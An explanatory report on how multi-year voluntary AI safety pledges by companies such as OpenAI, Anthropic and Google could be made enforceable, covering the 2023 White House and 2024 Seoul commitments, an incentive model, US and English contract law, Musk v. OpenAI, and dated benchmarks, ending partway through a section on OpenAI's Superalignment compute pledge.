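# How voluntary multi-year AI safety commitments can be made binding

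## What AI companies have promised, and why long promises are hard to keep

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise that no law required the company to make. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, have made many of them. They have promised governments and the public that they will test models for dangerous abilities before release, let outsiders look for faults, pay for safety research and, in some cases, hold a model back. Much of the world's AI policy in those years consisted of such promises.

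Most of the promises run for years or have no end date, and hardly any carry a penalty for abandoning them. A company that makes such a promise is saying what its managers will do in 2029 or 2031, with products that do not exist yet and against rivals nobody can predict.

Environmental policy has relied on similar agreements since at least the 1990s. *Industrial Voluntary Programs in Context*, a study by the American energy-efficiency group ACEEE, cites the International Energy Agency's definition of such an agreement as "essentially a contract between the government and industry", or as negotiated targets with commitments and time schedules for everyone involved. AI pledges usually fall short of this definition because they have parties and aims but seldom a measurable target or a schedule for reaching it.

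AI companies' safety promises can be sorted by what the company has to do. A conduct pledge commits it to certain practices, such as testing a model, publishing a report, or paying a reward to people who find flaws. A spending pledge commits it to putting money or computing power (compute) into something, such as safety research. A restraint pledge commits it to refraining from something, usually training or releasing a model whose dangers it cannot control.

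These pledges differ in when they burden the company and in who can see a breach. Testing and reporting cost a moderate sum at each release, and any outsider can see whether the report came out, though not necessarily whether the tests were any good. Spending pledges require money every year, and a cut can go unnoticed for a long time because it happens inside the company's accounts. Restraint costs nothing until a model crosses the pledge's threshold. The company may then have to give up its most valuable product, quite possibly while a competitor is about to release a similar one.

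### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. His administration announced in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that it had secured promises from them and would also pursue legislation.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full list of eight commitments. The companies would do internal and external red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find out what harm it can do, in areas including biological weapons, hacking and the model's capacity to copy itself. They would share information about risks with each other and with governments. They would guard their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and reward outsiders who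 report vulnerabilities. They would develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what each major new model can and cannot do. They would also research societal risks such as discrimination, and use AI to work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

Nearly all of these promises are about conduct. The items on security, societal risks and great challenges imply spending, but the companies did not name an amount, a share of a budget or a year. They also promised no restraint. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out soon afterwards that the companies had not explained how red-teaming results would inform the decision to release. A company could test a model, find something alarming, report it, release the model anyway and still keep to the letter of the eight items.

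The July promises covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, practically every leading model since then is in scope. If the frontier moves as new models are released, a company that stays slightly behind the leader has no obligations. Eight more companies joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) compared each of these companies' new models with the most advanced model that the company itself had produced, so a firm well behind the leaders still had duties whenever it surpassed its own best model.

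The companies meant the promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and the White House called them a "bridge to government action". Nobody specified whose regulations would count, or what would happen if none came. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Bill Gates was still asking Congress for immediate legislation on AI in December 2026. The promises were meant as a stopgap but had become open-ended, with no date on which anyone had to check or renew them.

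Some action followed quickly. Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety practices, though Ee and O'Brien noted that the other three companies in the July announcement had not joined. In October OpenAI (2023) published an account of its progress, which included work on its Preparedness Framework, a policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. But on the day of the announcement the Associated Press had reported, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), that some of the promises called for third-party oversight and nobody had settled who would audit the companies or hold them to account. Outside researchers later tried to measure compliance.

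### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Ten months later, companies also promised restraint. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included all seven companies from July 2023, and Cohere and IBM from the September round. The newcomers were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai, which added organisations from China, the Gulf, France and South Korea. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025).

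Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promises to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In the framework, the company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explains how it will keep risks below them. It also checks whether a model has crossed a threshold. If no safeguard can bring the risk back down, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

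That is a real pledge of restraint, and far stronger than anything from 2023, but it leaves the company in charge of every step. The company chooses the thresholds (with input from its home government "as appropriate"), judges whether a model has crossed one, and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Its approach "may evolve in the future", provided it gives public reasons. It may withhold details from the public if releasing them would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. The signatories also promised to "continually invest" in these abilities and to assign "sufficient resources", again without giving a figure.

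Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, claimed in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* that the commitments "ensure the world's leading AI companies will provide transparency and accountability" on their plans.

The February 2025 deadline gave outsiders something definite to check, which the 2023 promises had not done. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, kept a tracker of the sixteen original signatories. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, six had met the commitments in full, four had met them in part, and six had fallen short. This is consistent with METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which had entries for ten of the sixteen in early 2025. Of the other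 six, IBM had summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI on devices, and Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published no framework. Although they had signed, some of these companies may have felt that they built no frontier models, since the commitments applied only to systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

Publishing a framework is also easier than following it. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) drew up 65 criteria to establish what each framework commits the company to do.

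### The Dumfries House Principles of 2026

A recent set of British principles is looser still. In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI executives to talks at Dumfries House in Scotland. At a Buckingham Palace reception on 4 December, the Ditchley Foundation, a charity, published ten principles that came out of the talks. Prime Minister Andy Burnham attended, but the principles are not a government document, and according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), they were not intended to prescribe a regulatory system.

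Under the principles, AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", as quoted in WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, and humans must stay in control of it. Only humans may decide to kill or convict someone. Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI* reports the foundation's view that investment in safety would need to grow as the technology advances, and describes the whole framework as non-binding.

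It is not even clear who signed. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the "signatories" and called the binding nature of the principles unclear. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) has it that the companies helped with the drafting and that none formally signed, and that there is no enforcement and no duty to report. Freedom Bunker is a weak source next to the BBC, so the point stays open. Either way, anyone who wanted to hold a company to these principles in 2029 would first have to show that the company had made a promise. (The White House accord of September 2026 at least has named signatories and, since December, some deadlines.)

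### Why a sincere promise can fail in its third year

A company may fully intend to keep a commitment when it signs, yet later prefer to break it, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when the choice that looked best at the start no longer looks best once it is time to carry it out.

Long safety pledges are hard to keep because a company benefits from them before it has to deliver. Making the promise immediately brings good press, goodwill from ministers, and perhaps a government in less of a hurry to legislate. By year three the company already has these benefits, and it neither gains them again by keeping the promise nor loses them by breaking it. Jimmy Pham of The Midas Project described this problem when he warned of companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises while failing to follow through".

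Circumstances also change. Giving up a tenth of the compute budget is harder when every other team is short of chips. When a rival advances, perhaps one that never made the promise, each month of extra testing means lost customers. A new chief executive may inherit an expensive promise that a predecessor got the credit for making. The government that received the promise changes leaders too. The web page with the White House announcement of September 2023 is now in an archive, under a notice that it is historical material "frozen in time".

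Bad incentives and changed circumstances call for different remedies. If circumstances have changed, it may be sensible to revise the pledge. Anthropic revised its own policy in 2026, and whether that was sensible is discussed later. If the company simply no longer gains from keeping its pledge, revising it amounts to breaking it. The two cases are hard to tell apart from outside, and a company that no longer gains from its pledge has a strong incentive to say that circumstances have changed.

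At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Less than six months had passed, so slow organisation may explain the delay as well as a change of heart would. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) offers longer-term evidence, reporting on the Future of Life Institute's grading of nine companies. Seven outside reviewers marked existential safety, meaning protection against the most extreme risks, as the weakest category across the industry. However, the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on such risks, and four of the nine companies did not answer its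 survey.

Other industries have also made long voluntary commitments. After the Kyoto climate conference of 1997, European carmakers agreed with the European Commission to cut emissions over about a decade. The Commission reserved the right to propose a law if they made too little progress. Cordes wrote that until a law existed, missing the goals could harm only the carmakers' public image.

Japan is a more encouraging case. Companies in 58 business associations joined a climate plan under the Keidanren, the country's main business federation, and came to treat its non-binding targets as commitments they had to meet. Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work* gives likely reasons: close ties between the companies and the federation, the threat of a tax or a cap-and-trade scheme, and a sense of social responsibility. Some of this may be peculiar to Japan, but the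 first two pressures could in principle be recreated elsewhere.

### The incentive condition

A short formula puts these pressures in one place. Call G what the company gains by breaking the pledge in a given year, that is, what it saves. Call p the chance that someone detects the breach. If that happens, the company suffers an enforceable penalty S and loses trust worth R. If nobody notices, it loses nothing. Its expected loss is therefore p × (S + R), and a company that looks only at the money keeps the pledge when

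G < p × (S + R).

The formula leaves out the benefit of having made the promise because the company keeps that benefit whether or not it now follows through. This is the problem of time inconsistency. Rising costs and advancing rivals increase G, the gain from breaking the promise. A new leader who cares less about the company's old reputation will assign a lower value to R, the reputational loss from breaking it.

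From here on, this report uses an invented laboratory as its example. The laboratory has a research-compute budget of $2 billion a year and pledges 10% of it to safety research from 2027 to 2031, which is $200 million a year and $1 billion over the five years. So far the pledge is only a public statement, with no reporting, auditor or penalty.

The laboratory saves $200 million if it skips one year. If the chance that anyone finds out is 50%, skipping loses money on average only when S + R exceeds $200 million ÷ 0.5, or $400 million. Since S is zero, lost trust alone must exceed that amount. The threshold falls to about $222 million if the chance of detection is 90%, and rises to $2 billion if it is 10%. Nobody can measure R this precisely, but these figures give a sense of how large the loss of trust must be to deter skipping when nobody is checking.

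A partial breach can be harder to deter than a complete one. Suppose the laboratory spends 5% instead of the promised 10% and counts some ordinary product testing as safety research to cover the difference. It saves only $100 million, but the chance of detection might drop to one in ten, in which case the loss from being caught would have to exceed $1 billion to deter it. Companies will therefore probably let spending pledges erode gradually and seldom renounce them.

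Looking at one year at a time can also understate the penalty needed. If the laboratory gives up the pledge for good in 2029, it saves $600 million over the three remaining years. If each year brings a separate one-in-two chance of detection, the chance of being caught at least once is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If the penalty and the loss of trust fall only once, together they must exceed 600 ÷ 0.875, or about $686 million, to deter the laboratory. A single loss of $500 million would therefore stop it from skipping one year but not from abandoning the pledge, because breaches after the first detection bring no further loss. A penalty that applies again in every year of breach does not have this weakness.

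Ten of the sixteen companies failed to do all they had promised by the Seoul deadline. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, so p was close to 1, and writing one costs little next to training a model. With no penalty in place, either R was very small for those companies, or G was larger than the cost of writing the document because a published threshold can embarrass the company later, or both.

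The expected penalty for breaking a promise is the chance of detection multiplied by the resulting loss, so raising one achieves nothing while the other is zero. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made a version of this argument around the time of the summit. In ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*, they call evaluations "meaningless without the necessary enforcement powers" to block a release. That goes a little too far, since a bad public result can damage trust in a company even when no regulator can act on it, but it is right about any company with little trust to lose.

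The condition leaves things out. Real companies contain people who would keep a promise at a loss because they gave their word, or because they believe in the safety work. The Japanese case suggests that such motives count for something. They are also the first thing to go when those people leave, so it makes sense to ask what would hold the laboratory to its pledge without them. Each of the available mechanisms works on one or two terms of the formula:

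| Mechanism | Main term | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Dated benchmarks | p | A missed date is easier to spot than slow neglect |
| Limits on revising the pledge | p and R | The company finds it harder to pass off a breach as an update |
| Reporting and outside checks | p | Someone other than the company examines the spending |
| Triggers from loan agreements | S | A stated cost follows a breach without a new decision |
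| Money or shares committed in advance | G | The company has already parted with the money, so a breach saves little |
| A right for someone else to enforce | S and p | A party with a reason to watch can also sue |
| Laws against false statements | S | Regulators or investors can act on a misleading claim |
| Reputation | R | Customers, staff and governments withdraw their trust |

S is zero by assumption for the laboratory's bare statement. It is usually close to zero for real pledges too, even public, specific and signed ones, mostly because of contract law.

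## Why courts seldom order a company to keep a public pledge

Suppose the invented laboratory skips its safety research in 2028 and somebody sues. However sincere the promise was, an American judge would first ask whether the laboratory had made a bargain with anyone, because contract law mainly enforces bargains. The rules come largely from state court decisions. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, has summarized them in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which judges often follow although it is not a statute.

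### Offer and exchange

A contract begins with an offer, a statement that invites someone to accept a deal. It also needs consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something in exchange for what it gets from the other. A laboratory that announces on its website that it will devote 10% of its compute to safety research invites nobody to accept and asks for nothing in return. Legally, the announcement looks like a promise to make a gift, which courts do not normally enforce.

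A public announcement can still be an offer. In the best-known example, the English case *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), a manufacturer had advertised £100 for anyone who used its remedy as directed and still caught influenza. Mrs Carlill did both, and the company had to pay. The advertisement was an offer because the company had asked readers to do something definite. Of the White House commitments of 2023, only the rewards for people who report vulnerabilities could work in the same way, because the others don't call for the public to do anything. If a company publishes the terms of a reward and a researcher then finds a flaw that qualifies, she has probably accepted an offer.

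A benefit counts as consideration only if the company asked for it in exchange for its promise and the other side gave it on those terms. The companies gained goodwill and perhaps slower legislation, but these benefits merely followed from their promises, so they are not consideration. The Biden administration announced in July 2023 that it would pursue legislation as well, so it gave nothing up. The Seoul signatories made their promises together, but none of them made its promise in exchange for anyone else's.

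### Terms a judge can apply

A real bargain also fails as a contract if its terms are too vague. Under section 33 of the Restatement, the terms must let a court decide whether a breach has occurred and what remedy to give. The phrase "sufficient resources" in the Seoul commitments is too vague for a court to decide either.

The laboratory's 10% pledge is much better, but a defence lawyer could still dispute its terms. It is unclear whether the research-compute budget includes rented chips or training runs for commercial products, and whether safety research includes teaching a chatbot to refuse rude requests. The lawyer could also dispute how the compute is priced. If the market rate for an hour of chip time is twice what the hour costs the laboratory, it can book $100 million of spending as $200 million of safety research. Courts often fill small gaps by looking at what is customary in a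 trade, but AI safety research has few settled customs.

A company's freedom to revise its pledge is a bigger obstacle to enforcement than any of these gaps. Lawyers call a promise illusory if the company may drop it whenever it likes, and an illusory promise cannot serve as one side of a bargain.

### Reliance without a bargain

Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, American courts sometimes enforce a promise even though the promisor received nothing in return. Section 90 of the Restatement of Contracts sets three conditions: the company should reasonably have expected its promise to make someone act or refrain from acting, the promise must have had that effect, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. Even then, the judge may limit the remedy, for instance to what the person lost by relying on the promise.

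Two industrial cases suggest how courts would treat a company's public assurances. In the late 1970s, managers at U.S. Steel told workers in Youngstown, Ohio, that their mills would stay open as long as they made a profit. The workers accepted changes to raise output, but the company closed the mills anyway. The workers sued, and a federal appeals court ruled against them in 1980, largely because it accepted the company's method of calculating profit, by which the mills were unprofitable. In Michigan, Ypsilanti Township granted General Motors tax relief after the company spoke of continued production and jobs at its Willow Run plant. In 1993 a trial judge ordered the company not to move the work to Texas, but the state's court of appeals reversed the order within months. It treated the company's statements as the usual talk of a business seeking a tax break and concluded that the township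 should not have relied on them.

These plaintiffs had a stronger case than almost anyone could bring over an AI pledge, because they could identify the people who made the assurances and had lost by changing their own conduct in response. An engineer who turned down another job because of a laboratory's pledge has also acted on an assurance, as has a university that hired staff to use promised compute, but someone who merely felt reassured by a safety framework has not. The engineer would probably recover her lost salary at most, and she would not get a judgment ordering the laboratory to spend $200 million on safety research. She would also have to explain why it was reasonable to rely on a document that the laboratory had reserved the right to change.

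### Why promises to charities fare better

Courts have long been more willing to enforce promises made to charities. The leading case is *Allegheny College v. National Chautauqua County Bank*, which New York's highest court decided in 1927. Mary Yates Johnston had promised the college $5,000, payable after her death, for a memorial fund in her name. She paid $1,000 during her lifetime and then withdrew the promise, and the college sued her estate for the rest. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo found for the college, reasoning that it had taken on a duty to maintain the memorial when it accepted the $1,000, and that this duty was consideration for the whole sum. This is weak evidence of a bargain, and Cardozo seems to have wanted the college to win.

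Section 90(2) of the Restatement reaches the same result openly, by making a charitable subscription (a promise to give to a charity) binding without proof that anyone relied on it. Iowa's supreme court took this approach in *Salsbury v. Northwestern Bell* (1974), where it enforced a telephone company's voluntary promise to give a new college $15,000 in three yearly payments.

Courts in other states have refused to go that far. In *Congregation Kadimah Toras-Moshe v. DeLeo* (1989), a dying man had promised his synagogue $25,000, and the synagogue had budgeted the money for a library. The highest court of Massachusetts held that budgeting the money was not reliance and refused to enforce the promise.

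The laboratory cannot use this route under its current pledge, because it has promised to spend its own money on its own research, and none of that money will go to a charity. The policy behind the rule also suits the laboratory's case poorly. Courts protect charities partly because charities depend on pledges and plan around them, whereas a commercial laboratory makes its pledge partly to win customers and calm regulators.

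The position changes if the laboratory promises part of the compute to somebody else. Suppose it pledges $20 million a year, out of the $200 million, to a non-profit university centre for AI safety. In Iowa the centre could probably enforce the promise without showing that it had relied on it. In Massachusetts it would need to show that it had hired people or signed leases because of the promise. Under Cardozo's reasoning, it would also help if the centre had taken on some duty in return, such as running a fellowship in the laboratory's name. The pledge of the remaining $180 million would still be unenforceable.

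### Who may sue

Most people who would want a company to keep a safety pledge are not parties to it. Under contract law, the person who received a promise (the promisee) can sue, and so can an outsider whom the parties to the contract meant to benefit (a third-party beneficiary). Outsiders who would have benefited, but whom the parties did not mean to benefit, cannot.

Members of the public usually cannot enforce a contract, even one made for the public's good. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), several companies had taken federal money and agreed to train and employ jobless residents of East Los Angeles. They failed to provide the jobs, and residents who would have qualified for them sued. California's supreme court held that the residents could not enforce the contracts, because the government had meant to improve the neighbourhood as a whole, not to give each resident a claim against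 the companies. A citizen who fears an unsafe AI model has an even weaker connection to any contract than those residents had.

Federal courts also require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury, because Article III of the US Constitution limits them to real disputes. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a risk of future harm that has not occurred is generally not enough for damages. A plaintiff seeking an order to prevent the harm may still rely on the risk if it is imminent and substantial. State courts have their own standing rules, some looser, but a plaintiff there still needs a right under the contract.

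### What a court could order

When a proper plaintiff proves a breach, the usual remedy is money, enough to put her where she would have been if the company had kept its promise. She must prove the amount with reasonable certainty.

Proving a loss from a broken safety pledge is close to impossible, because the harm is a slightly higher risk spread over a very large number of people. If a skipped year of research raised the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in ten thousand, the expected harm would be $100 million, or about 29 cents for each of 340 million Americans. The one-in-ten-thousand figure is invented for this example, and nobody could prove the real one. A plaintiff who proves a breach but no loss typically receives nominal damages, perhaps a dollar, and in the United States she usually pays her own lawyers.

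Courts order specific performance, which means doing what was promised, only where money is an inadequate remedy. Even if a safety pledge meets that test, two other rules make such an order unlikely. Under section 366 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a court may refuse if the burden of supervising performance would be out of proportion to the benefit. Section 367 rules out orders to perform personal services. An order to carry out five years of safety research would raise both problems. The judge would have to keep deciding which projects count as safety work and whether the teams have enough chips, and she could not make good researchers stay or work hard. An unwilling laboratory could meet the pledged figure and still produce nothing useful.

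Courts can more easily order a company not to do something than order it to act. In *Walgreen v. Sara Creek* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld an order that held a shopping centre's landlord to its promise to a pharmacy not to admit a competitor. The pharmacy's lease had ten years left, and Judge Richard Posner reasoned that ten years of lost sales would be very hard to estimate, while the order needed little supervision. By this reasoning, a court could enforce a promise not to release a model more easily than a promise to spend money. The order would be short, and everyone could see if the company disobeyed it. It would be harder to show that the model had crossed the threshold at which the promise applies, which the company decides for itself under the Seoul commitments.

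English law differs on several of these points. A company can bind itself without getting anything in return by making its promise in a deed, a formal document executed in a prescribed way. Without a deed, promissory estoppel generally serves only as a defence, so nobody can bring a claim on reliance alone. Charities get no special help. In *Re Hudson* (1885), a donor who had promised £20,000 in five yearly instalments died after paying £12,000, and his estate did not have to pay the rest. Under a 1999 act, outsiders can enforce a contract that names or describes them if the parties meant them to have that right. English judges are at least as cautious as American ones about ordering specific performance. In 1997 the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket keep trading for the roughly nineteen years left on its lease.

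### Musk v. OpenAI

The case that came closest to testing an AI company's early promises concerned a promise to remain a nonprofit. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a charity in December 2015. They agreed among themselves that safety should be "a first-class requirement", according to a January 2026 ruling (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). Musk gave about $38 million. In September 2017, when the others were considering a for-profit arm, he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. Brockman gave similar assurances, but in November he wrote in private notes that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary and moved its staff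 and substantially all its intellectual property there. Musk sued in August 2024.

Musk's contract claim was weak from the start. He alleged a "Founding Agreement" that ruled out OpenAI's shift to for-profit, but he did not produce one and pointed to the certificate of incorporation instead (Fortune, 2024). At a hearing, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked him why he had put in tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. His lawyer replied that the relationship with Altman was at the time "built on trust" (Fortune, 2025). In March 2025 the judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case was pending. Courthouse News reported that there was a series of emails but no contract or gift document with terms and conditions.

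The judge dismissed the claim of an express contract in May 2025 because emails exchanged between 2015 and 2019 did not amount to one. She let Musk continue with another claim, for an implied-in-fact contract, which a court infers from how people behaved (ruling extracted in Reason, 2025). At that stage he only had to make the claim plausible. In October, when the judge required him to choose, he dropped it in favour of unjust enrichment, the claim that OpenAI had kept a benefit it had no right to keep. No court therefore decided whether the founders' conduct had created a contract. Commentary such as the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost, but the core question* wrongly states that the jury also ruled on a founding contract.

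The charitable trust claim went further. A charitable trust arises when someone hands over property for a charitable purpose and intends to create a trust. Gonzalez Rogers made two rulings on the claim in January 2026 that matter beyond this dispute.

OpenAI had argued that a donor cannot enforce such a trust. Until 1964, only the attorney general could do so in California. The state's supreme court then allowed people with a "special interest" in a trust to sue to enforce it, and a later court let a donor sue the UCLA Foundation over a professorship the donor had endowed and the university had not properly filled. Gonzalez Rogers concluded that Musk had standing too, even though his money had passed through intermediaries that legally owned it on the way.

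The judge also had to consider what Musk's donations were for. A gift can create a trust only if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, rather than for a charity's general purposes. OpenAI maintained that Musk's donations were for general purposes. Musk replied that he had given the money on the terms that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and be open source. The judge found enough evidence on both sides to leave the question for trial.

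The trial did not answer that question. Musk dropped his fraud claims just before it began, leaving two of his original 26 claims (Fortune, 2026). He sought up to $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm, and orders to restore OpenAI's nonprofit status and remove Altman and Brockman. On 18 May 2026, nine jurors took about two hours to find that he had sued too late. He had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he filed, they decided, according to *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026). Under the instructions on the verdict form, this finding meant they were to skip the other questions. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it two days later.

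Musk said he would appeal. Because other claims in the lawsuit are still open, he first asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the two he had lost. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary, she had not granted it by 10 August and he had not filed a notice of appeal. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reported that in July she appointed a retired judge to mediate, with antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims still pending. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026), from late November, mentions only Musk's stated intention about the appeal. The trial it announces for 15 March 2027 in Texas is for a separate antitrust suit by Musk's companies.

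The case therefore sets no precedent on whether an AI company must keep its public promises. The rulings made before the case ended came from a single trial judge and do not bind other courts. They offer safety pledges little help in any case, because Musk's standing came from the $38 million he donated. A customer or minister who has only read a laboratory's pledge has given it nothing to hold in trust, but donors to non-profit laboratories could use the January ruling if they put in writing what their money is for.

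The time limits in Musk's case also matter for other pledges. He had three years to bring his trust claim and, on the judge's reading, two for unjust enrichment. He argued that OpenAI had changed so gradually that he could not have grasped the full extent before 2023, but the jury did not accept this. Spending pledges are likely to erode gradually too. California allows four years for a claim on a written contract, but someone with a right to enforce the laboratory's pledge could still lose it while waiting to see whether a small shortfall in 2027 turns into a large one.

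### Drafting a pledge that a court could enforce

A company that wanted to be bound could fix most of this in a page. The laboratory might sign an agreement with the university centre along these lines:

> Each year from 2027 to 2031, the Laboratory will devote at least 10% of its research compute, valued at cost, to projects of the kinds listed in Schedule A. In return, the Centre will employ at least ten researchers to review those projects and will give the Laboratory their findings. If the Laboratory falls short, it will give the Centre free use of compute equal in value to the shortfall by 31 March of the next year.

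The centre is now a named promisee, so nobody has to argue about whether the public may sue. It gives its reviews in return for the promise. Courts rarely ask whether the two sides of a bargain are equally valuable, so work worth ten salaries can support a promise worth $1 billion, but the centre must actually do the work. The schedule and the valuation at cost deal with the obvious disputes over definitions.

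The last sentence lets a judge order one measurable transfer instead of supervising a research programme, and the centre does not have to prove what the missing research would have achieved. The parties need to set the amount with some care, because courts refuse to enforce a sum whose purpose is to punish. They could also send disputes to an arbitrator.

A signed agreement is also harder for a company to ignore when it makes later deals. Each time Microsoft invested in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI assured it in writing that their agreements would not breach any obligation to a third party. If Musk had had a signed agreement, OpenAI would have had to tell Microsoft about it or give a false assurance.

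The drawback of a promise that a court can enforce is that the company's lawyers will negotiate its wording closely. The laboratory might offer only 4% in an enforceable promise, after announcing 10% on its website. Over the five years, 4% comes to $400 million, the same amount the 10% pledge would deliver if the laboratory kept it for two years and then dropped it. The enforceable promise funds more safety research only if the laboratory would have dropped the looser one before the end of 2028. Its announcement will look less impressive in either case.

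The clause also has a limited effect on the incentive condition. Suppose that in 2029 the laboratory spends $120 million instead of $200 million. It saves $80 million, but owes the centre $80 million if anyone detects the breach. If the chance of detection is even, the laboratory still gains on average from breaking its promise unless the trust it would lose is worth more than $80 million. Without the clause, that threshold would be $160 million. With the clause and enough access to the accounts for the centre to catch nine shortfalls in ten, it would be about $9 million.

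## Dividing a long pledge into dated benchmarks

The agreement with the university centre only helps if the centre can tell, each year, whether the laboratory has fallen short. A promise covering 2027 to 2031 as a whole does not allow that. If the laboratory owes $1 billion of safety research by the end of 2031 and has done almost none by the end of 2029, it can answer every complaint by pointing out, truthfully, that it has two years left. The usual remedy is to divide the promise into benchmarks, meaning dated, measurable results that show whether it is on course. (AI researchers also use the word for tests of what a model can do, which are a different thing.)

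### What a benchmark has to settle

The company first has to decide what to count. It could count spending, but the money can be spent on chips that then sit idle. Hours of chip time used are harder to fake, though they need converting whenever a new generation of chips does the same work in half the time.

A percentage pledge also needs to specify its base, because 10% of each year's research compute grows with the company, while 10% of the 2026 figure is fixed. (The value of a pledge of company shares likewise changes with the company's value.) The laboratory can also reduce what it owes by reclassifying spending. If it relabels $500 million of its $2 billion research budget as product development, a pledge of 10% of that budget falls from $200 million to $150 million.

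Outsiders also can't judge a pledge unless they know the baseline, which is what the company was already doing. If the laboratory spent $140 million on safety research in 2026, its five-year, $1 billion pledge adds only $60 million a year, or $300 million in total, though that may still be worth having.

The company also has to set an amount for each year and a deadline for publishing the result, and choose someone to measure it, preferably an outsider with access to the usage records.

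The last decision is what happens after a shortfall. Suppose the laboratory spends $150 million in 2027, which is $50 million less than it pledged. The pledge could let it carry the $50 million forward, so that it owes $250 million in 2028. It could instead require the laboratory to make up the $50 million within a few months, on top of the normal amount for 2028. Or it could treat the shortfall as an immediate breach, whatever the laboratory does later. If shortfalls carry forward, a laboratory that defers its spending every year ends up owing nearly everything in the final year, without having breached the pledge before then. An immediate breach is harsh if the laboratory fell short only because a supplier delivered the chips late. The best compromise is probably a short period for making up the difference, followed by a breach if the laboratory fails to do so.

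### OpenAI's 20% of compute

OpenAI made the best-known pledge of resources to AI safety on 5 July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to working out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It was starting a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to do this work.

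OpenAI's July 2023 compute pledge specified a percentage, a period and a subject, which made it far more specific than anything in the White House commitments that OpenAI joined later that month. It still left most of the decisions open. The word "secured" might mean the chips running at the time, or it might include chips on order and capacity under contract. Reporters disagreed from the start about what the percentage applied to. The Decoder took it to be "today's secured computing power", while the South China Morning Post's wording could also cover compute that OpenAI had yet to obtain.

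The difference is large in a growing company. If, for illustration, OpenAI's total compute doubled every year, a fifth of its July 2023 compute would be 20% of the total in the first year, 10% in the second, 5% in the third and 2.5% in the fourth.

OpenAI had not set a yearly amount either. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted a source who said that nobody told the superalignment team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips (an invented number), the team would get 20,000 every year under the first reading and 5,000 every year under the second. Under the third, it would get 1,000 or 2,000 in each of the first three years and between 14,000 and 17,000 in the fourth.

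It was also unclear whose work counted. The announcement described the team's research as additional to OpenAI's work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT, which narrows the category. But it also said OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute", so compute that never reached the Superalignment team might still count.

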